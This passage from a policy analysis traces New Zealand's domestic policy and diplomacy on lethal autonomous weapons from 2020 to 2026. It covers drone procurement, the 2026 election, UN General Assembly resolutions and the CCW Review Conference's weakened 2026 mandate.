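Cabinet left much of the detail of its policy to be worked out later. In 2022 MFAT set up a working group to help with this and to let officials test their assumptions on people outside government. MFAT chose eight outside members from those who had expressed interest, among them the AI researchers Alistair Knott and Michael Witbrock. They joined officials from MFAT, the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force and the police. The group had an initial mandate of twelve months and was to meet online for four one-day sessions a year.

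The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes the group's meetings as "currently paused" and gives no reason. Officials can consult experts in other ways, but this group was best placed to help define the policy's ethical requirements and what counts as "sufficient" human control.

The Defence Force has not released any rules of its own on autonomous weapons. In May 2025 someone asked it for its assessments, policies and strategies on AI and autonomous weapons since 2021. Its reply in June (NZDF, 2025) contained no rules on autonomous weapons. The Defence Force named MFAT as the lead agency on the subject and referred to the Ministry of Defence for strategy. It also said it had no broad policy on AI because it was using AI only for research and trials, for example in processing sensor data.

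That is a reasonable explanation for having no AI policy, but it doesn't explain the lack of rules on autonomous weapons. A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI, as the Phalanx gun is. Its crews presumably have operating instructions, but Cabinet's policy doesn't set out how much human control an autonomous weapon must be under before the Defence Force buys or uses it. A general rule of that kind would also cover future weapons.

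### Buying drones

The Defence Force told RNZ (2025) in April 2025 that it had tested a loitering drone but owned no lethal drones. RNZ (2025) separately reported that in August 2025 the force had neither a doctrine nor a strategy for developing drones.

In 2026 the government nevertheless ordered a set of locally made air, land and sea drones for trials, including a "one way effector", which destroys itself when it hits its target, according to the National Party's *Kiwi drones to boost Defence capability*. In July it began looking for long-range strike drones, with a budget of NZ$100 million to NZ$300 million. The New Zealand Government's *Defence Force to modernise with strike drones* (2026) described these as "human-operated, non-autonomous systems".

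If the drones stay human-operated, the purchase is consistent with what New Zealand says at the UN, since its policy was never against drones as such. But according to the release, the government would confirm its requirements during the purchase. Jamming could create pressure to move away from human operation, because a pilot cannot steer a drone after the enemy has cut its radio link, and one remedy is to let software find the target and finish the attack. New Zealand law does not appear to forbid adding such software later.

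The Ministry of Defence's *Improving supply chain resilience* explains that the government also prefers drones that local companies can develop and maintain. This makes the petition's request for a ban on *developing* autonomous weapons in New Zealand more relevant than it was in 2020, when the country had a smaller drone industry.

### Ukraine's offer and the 2026 election

In 2025 Ukraine's ambassador, Vasyl Myroshnychenko, began suggesting that Ukraine and New Zealand build military drones together. He told the RNZ journalist Phil Pennington that by May 2026 the government had "the proposal on the table". The proposal became an election issue in October, when Labour's defence spokesperson, Damien O'Connor, told a campaign meeting that New Zealand "shouldn't engage in that at this point".

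Labour's written statement was more cautious. O'Connor said the party would not support buying lethal autonomous weapons and would back international efforts to ban them, but would ask officials about the risks, costs and benefits of other drone technology. Paul Goldsmith of National, the largest party in the government, said officials were studying the opportunities and ministers had not decided anything. The exchange comes from News Wire's *Labour rejects Ukraine drone offer, questions $12bn defence plan* (2026), an AI-written article that relays RNZ's reporting.

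Labour's promise went further than the policy it had adopted in government, which does not restrict what New Zealand buys. But the promise would not affect the strike drones as long as people operate them, and Labour did not define "lethal autonomous weapons". National was not clearly opposed to Labour's position, since in 2025 Collins had ruled out drones that hunt people on their own. The parties disagreed more about whether to deal with Ukraine and how much to spend on strike weapons than about autonomy.

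The election on 7 November produced no clear winner. The outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026). It can govern if the Opportunity Party, which has seven MPs, supports it. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58 seats, so they could not govern even with Opportunity's support. Negotiations were only just beginning on 4 December, according to *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (Neville, 2026).

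Goldsmith, who held the defence portfolio, lost his seat, and Todd McClay takes over as acting defence minister on 9 December, according to News Wire's *Luxon becomes acting Finance Minister as five ministers leave* (2026). It is less clear who is responsible for disarmament, and the separate post that Twyford held may have lapsed. When Thomas Harvey, a member of the public, requested information on killer robots in late 2024, Peters's office replied on behalf of Peters as Foreign Minister. His titles in the letters, reproduced in Harvey's *Killer Robots*, did not include disarmament. This is weak evidence that the post has lapsed, because Harvey had written to Peters as Foreign Minister.

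By early December, no new government had taken office to restate the policy. Until one does, caretaker ministers are expected to defer new policies and changes to existing ones where they can, so the position reconfirmed in January 2024 stands. If the coalition returns with Opportunity's support, three of the four parties involved will be ones that were in government when it was reconfirmed.

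## New Zealand's diplomacy in Geneva and New York, 2020 to 2026

New Zealand has put its name to several documents on autonomous weapons, from a joint commentary in 2020 to a formal proposal for treaty talks in October 2026. None is legally binding, but some would be much more awkward to back away from than others.

A national statement is the easiest to abandon, because the next delegate can drop a sentence, as New Zealand's did with ethics in 2024. A joint paper commits a state a little more, because the signatories have to agree on the wording and a government that later contradicts it lets the others down. However, the wording tends to be limited to what all of them can accept. Sponsoring a General Assembly resolution is a stronger commitment, since the state backs the text before anyone votes and usually helps to find votes for it. A formal proposal to negotiate commits a state the most,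 since its sponsors name a task and a deadline and have to take part in the talks if the others agree.

New Zealand made national statements throughout these years. In November 2024 its ambassador in Geneva, Lucy Duncan, told the other CCW parties that the convention had "continued value in setting international rules on specific weapons", according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention* (2024). At the time, New Zealand was also sponsoring a resolution in New York that would give autonomous weapons a second forum.

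### Joint papers in Geneva

In 2020 New Zealand and eight other states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico) sent the GGE a joint commentary on four of its eleven guiding principles. The commentary committed New Zealand to very little, since everybody had already adopted the principles, and this suited a government that still planned to rely on existing law. The grouping mattered later because six of its nine members, together with Panama, proposed a treaty protocol in 2026.

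Cabinet adopted its policy about a month before the Review Conference of December 2021, where New Zealand wanted an ambitious new mandate. Ten other states, mostly Latin American, had gone further by then. Human Rights Watch (2021) described them as an informal group that wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons and any autonomous weapon aimed at people.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the GGE failed to adopt a substantive report that year, largely because Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of the draft. The Belgian chair issued it as a summary under his own name, which left the conference with little agreed text to work from. The conference then told the GGE only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". New Zealand had announced its policy only weeks earlier, and the consensus rule was already an obstacle to it.

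In 2022 New Zealand joined 22 other states in a working paper on what the GGE should do next (United Nations, 2022). They wanted the group to acknowledge "the centrality of the human element in the use of force". Nine of the ten states that had asked for the wider ban in 2021 also signed the paper, which brought New Zealand closer to them, though this request was more modest.

The GGE got its stronger mandate in 2023, and from 2024 the Dutch chair's rolling text gave governments something specific to support. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, 39 of them CCW parties. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists New Zealand among the signatories. They called the rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations" within the CCW. They also praised its two-tier structure and noted growing agreement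 on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as New Zealand's own term, "sufficient" control.

The statement was a real step because New Zealand now said it was ready to negotiate on a particular draft. It was also a compromise, because the signatories asked for "an instrument" without saying that it should be legally binding, and used the word "lethal", which New Zealand normally leaves out. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted the statement, rather than New Zealand, according to a United Nations conference paper (2025).

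That November, 44 states, again including New Zealand, submitted the same text as a working paper to the annual meeting of CCW parties (United Nations, 2025). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. States had little chance to argue for the paper at the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings.

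Brazil delivered an updated version for 47 states at the GGE's final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. New Zealand very probably signed it, since it had signed both earlier versions and proposed treaty talks a month later. This is an inference, because Malawi and Samoa each signed one version but not the next.

Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had accepted the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations by the end of that session. But they had accepted versions written between May 2025 and the session's first day. Løvold reported that US and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions during the final week. The elements in the report that the GGE adopted by consensus were therefore weaker than those the 76 states had endorsed.

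### Four resolutions in New York

New Zealand and its partners began raising autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in 2023. The First Committee votes on a draft first, and then the full Assembly (the plenary) votes on it. The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | The Secretary-General should collect states' views and report on them | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
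| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 text (draft L.41) | The GGE should complete its elements with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 text (draft L.37) | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163–5–9 | Normally in December |

The vote totals on a resolution can differ between the committee and the plenary without any government changing its mind. Ten fewer states voted in the 2023 plenary than in the committee, probably because the plenary met three days before Christmas. The United States did change its position, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026.

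New Zealand voted for the 2023 resolution and answered its request for views with a submission to the Secretary-General in May 2024. It was one of 16 original sponsors of the 2024 draft, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and one of 21 in 2025. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) also lists Cuba as a sponsor, although Cuba was one of the states that had held up the GGE in 2021. New Zealand called itself a "main sponsor" of the 2025 text in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025). It presumably also voted for the 2026 text, two weeks after proposing negotiations itself.

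Kiribati sponsored the 2024 and 2025 drafts, and Tonga sponsored the 2025 draft. Neither country has joined the CCW, so they had a say in New York that they did not have in Geneva.

The sponsors did not try to open negotiations with any of these resolutions, although the Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote and they had the votes to pass almost anything they agreed on. They used the first two resolutions to gather opinions and the last two to advance the CCW's work. In its 2025 statement New Zealand praised the resolution for supporting the GGE's progress, which suggests it still hoped the GGE would succeed.

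The sponsors had good reason not to propose a rival process in New York. Many of the states that voted yes wanted negotiations "within the CCW", in the words of the 2025 joint statement, and might have abstained. A proposal would also have given sceptics an excuse to stop cooperating in Geneva while the GGE still had a mandate. But the sponsors' choice left the decision with the CCW, where each of the main opponents had a veto. Although Russia and the United States lost the First Committee vote of 29 October 2026 heavily, they could still stop the resolution from having any effect three weeks later.

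### The seven-state proposal

By mid-October 2026 New Zealand had formally proposed treaty negotiations with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama as co-sponsors. According to Løvold, the proposed mandate would have set up an expert group, open to all CCW parties, to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. The group was to meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, then submit a report containing the draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year. If adopted, the protocol would have been the CCW's sixth.

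This timetable was demanding by CCW standards. The GGE met for 10 days in 2026, in two five-day sessions, while the seven wanted 25 days in a year, with a text due at the end.

They were much less specific about the rules themselves. They listed no prohibitions or restrictions in the proposal and said negotiators should build on the GGE's conclusions, in particular the elements agreed in September. The seven were offering to start from the weakened text, presumably because every party, including the United States and Russia, had just accepted it. This also meant New Zealand did not have to say whether its proposed ban covers a weapon that is lawful but unacceptable on ethical grounds.

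The seven put their plan to the Review Conference instead of taking the majority route under Article 8, so a single objection could block it. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to press for voluntary measures with no firm deadline.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, circulated a draft mandate with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. This milder plan had five more days of negotiation than the seven wanted, spread over an extra year, but it kept the two things they cared about most, a mandate to negotiate and a protocol as the result.

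### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November. The dispute was about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, as Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Delegates did much of the later negotiating in private.

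The best account of that bargaining comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. He relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but he follows the draft almost hour by hour. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline like the one New Zealand had proposed. The one-year deadline was therefore a minority position even among states that wanted a treaty, before Russia had raised any objections.

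By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the draft were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. Somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then made concessions through the night, as the framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

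At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still included an instruction for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference adopted the resulting text before dawn.

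| | Seven-state proposal, October 2026 | Review Conference decision, 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time | Three sessions, 25 days in 2027 | Two more years, to 2028 |
| Result | A draft protocol by the end of 2027 | A draft instrument |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Undecided |

Russia was the last to hold out, but the United States also got much of what it wanted. According to Løvold, both countries gradually weakened the draft during the week, and Reuters named Israel as another opponent of binding rules. Once Russia made clear it would block the text, the United States and Israel had little need to do so.

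Consensus also gave the two sides unequal reasons to compromise. The GGE's mandate was due to end in 2026, and without an agreement the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons. Russia could accept that, but the states that wanted a treaty had spent more than a decade on the talks and stood to lose their only forum that included all the main military powers. They must have preferred each concession to leaving without an agreement.

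Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". New Zealand could have blocked the mandate, just as Russia could, but did not. A veto would have been out of character for a country that still saw value in the CCW, and would have let Russia blame somebody else for the collapse. Still, New Zealand accepted a mandate that fell well short of what it had formally proposed a month earlier.

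New Zealand appears not to have published its own statement from the conference, so it is unclear how hard its delegates fought for particular wording on the last night. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, spoke up for the initiative, telling reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### Is there still a way to a treaty?

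The outcome dismayed campaigners. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, called it "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk.

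Officials judged the agreement more favourably. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, and the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called it a significant achievement, though Nakamitsu conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The new mandate goes further than the last one, although Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE for "elements of an instrument", whereas the new mandate calls for drafting the instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" is also less of a defeat than it looks, since UN bodies have often used it in mandates for treaties. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate"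 a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The more serious loss is that the new mandate does not require the instrument to be binding.

The draft could still become a CCW protocol in 2028, but only if Russia and the United States drop their objections or decide not to press them. Neither has given any sign of doing so. Supporters could also call a negotiating conference under Article 8 or return to the General Assembly, this time to ask for negotiations there. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Belgium, one of the seven, had warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

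New Zealand has turned from the CCW to another forum before. In October 2006 it joined Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico and Sweden in asking a CCW Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions (the text is reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*). The conference did not agree. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, New Zealand hosted one of their conferences in Wellington in February 2008, and they adopted a treaty that May, after about eighteen months. The United States and Russia have never joined it, and both Russian and American-made cluster munitions have since been used in Ukraine.
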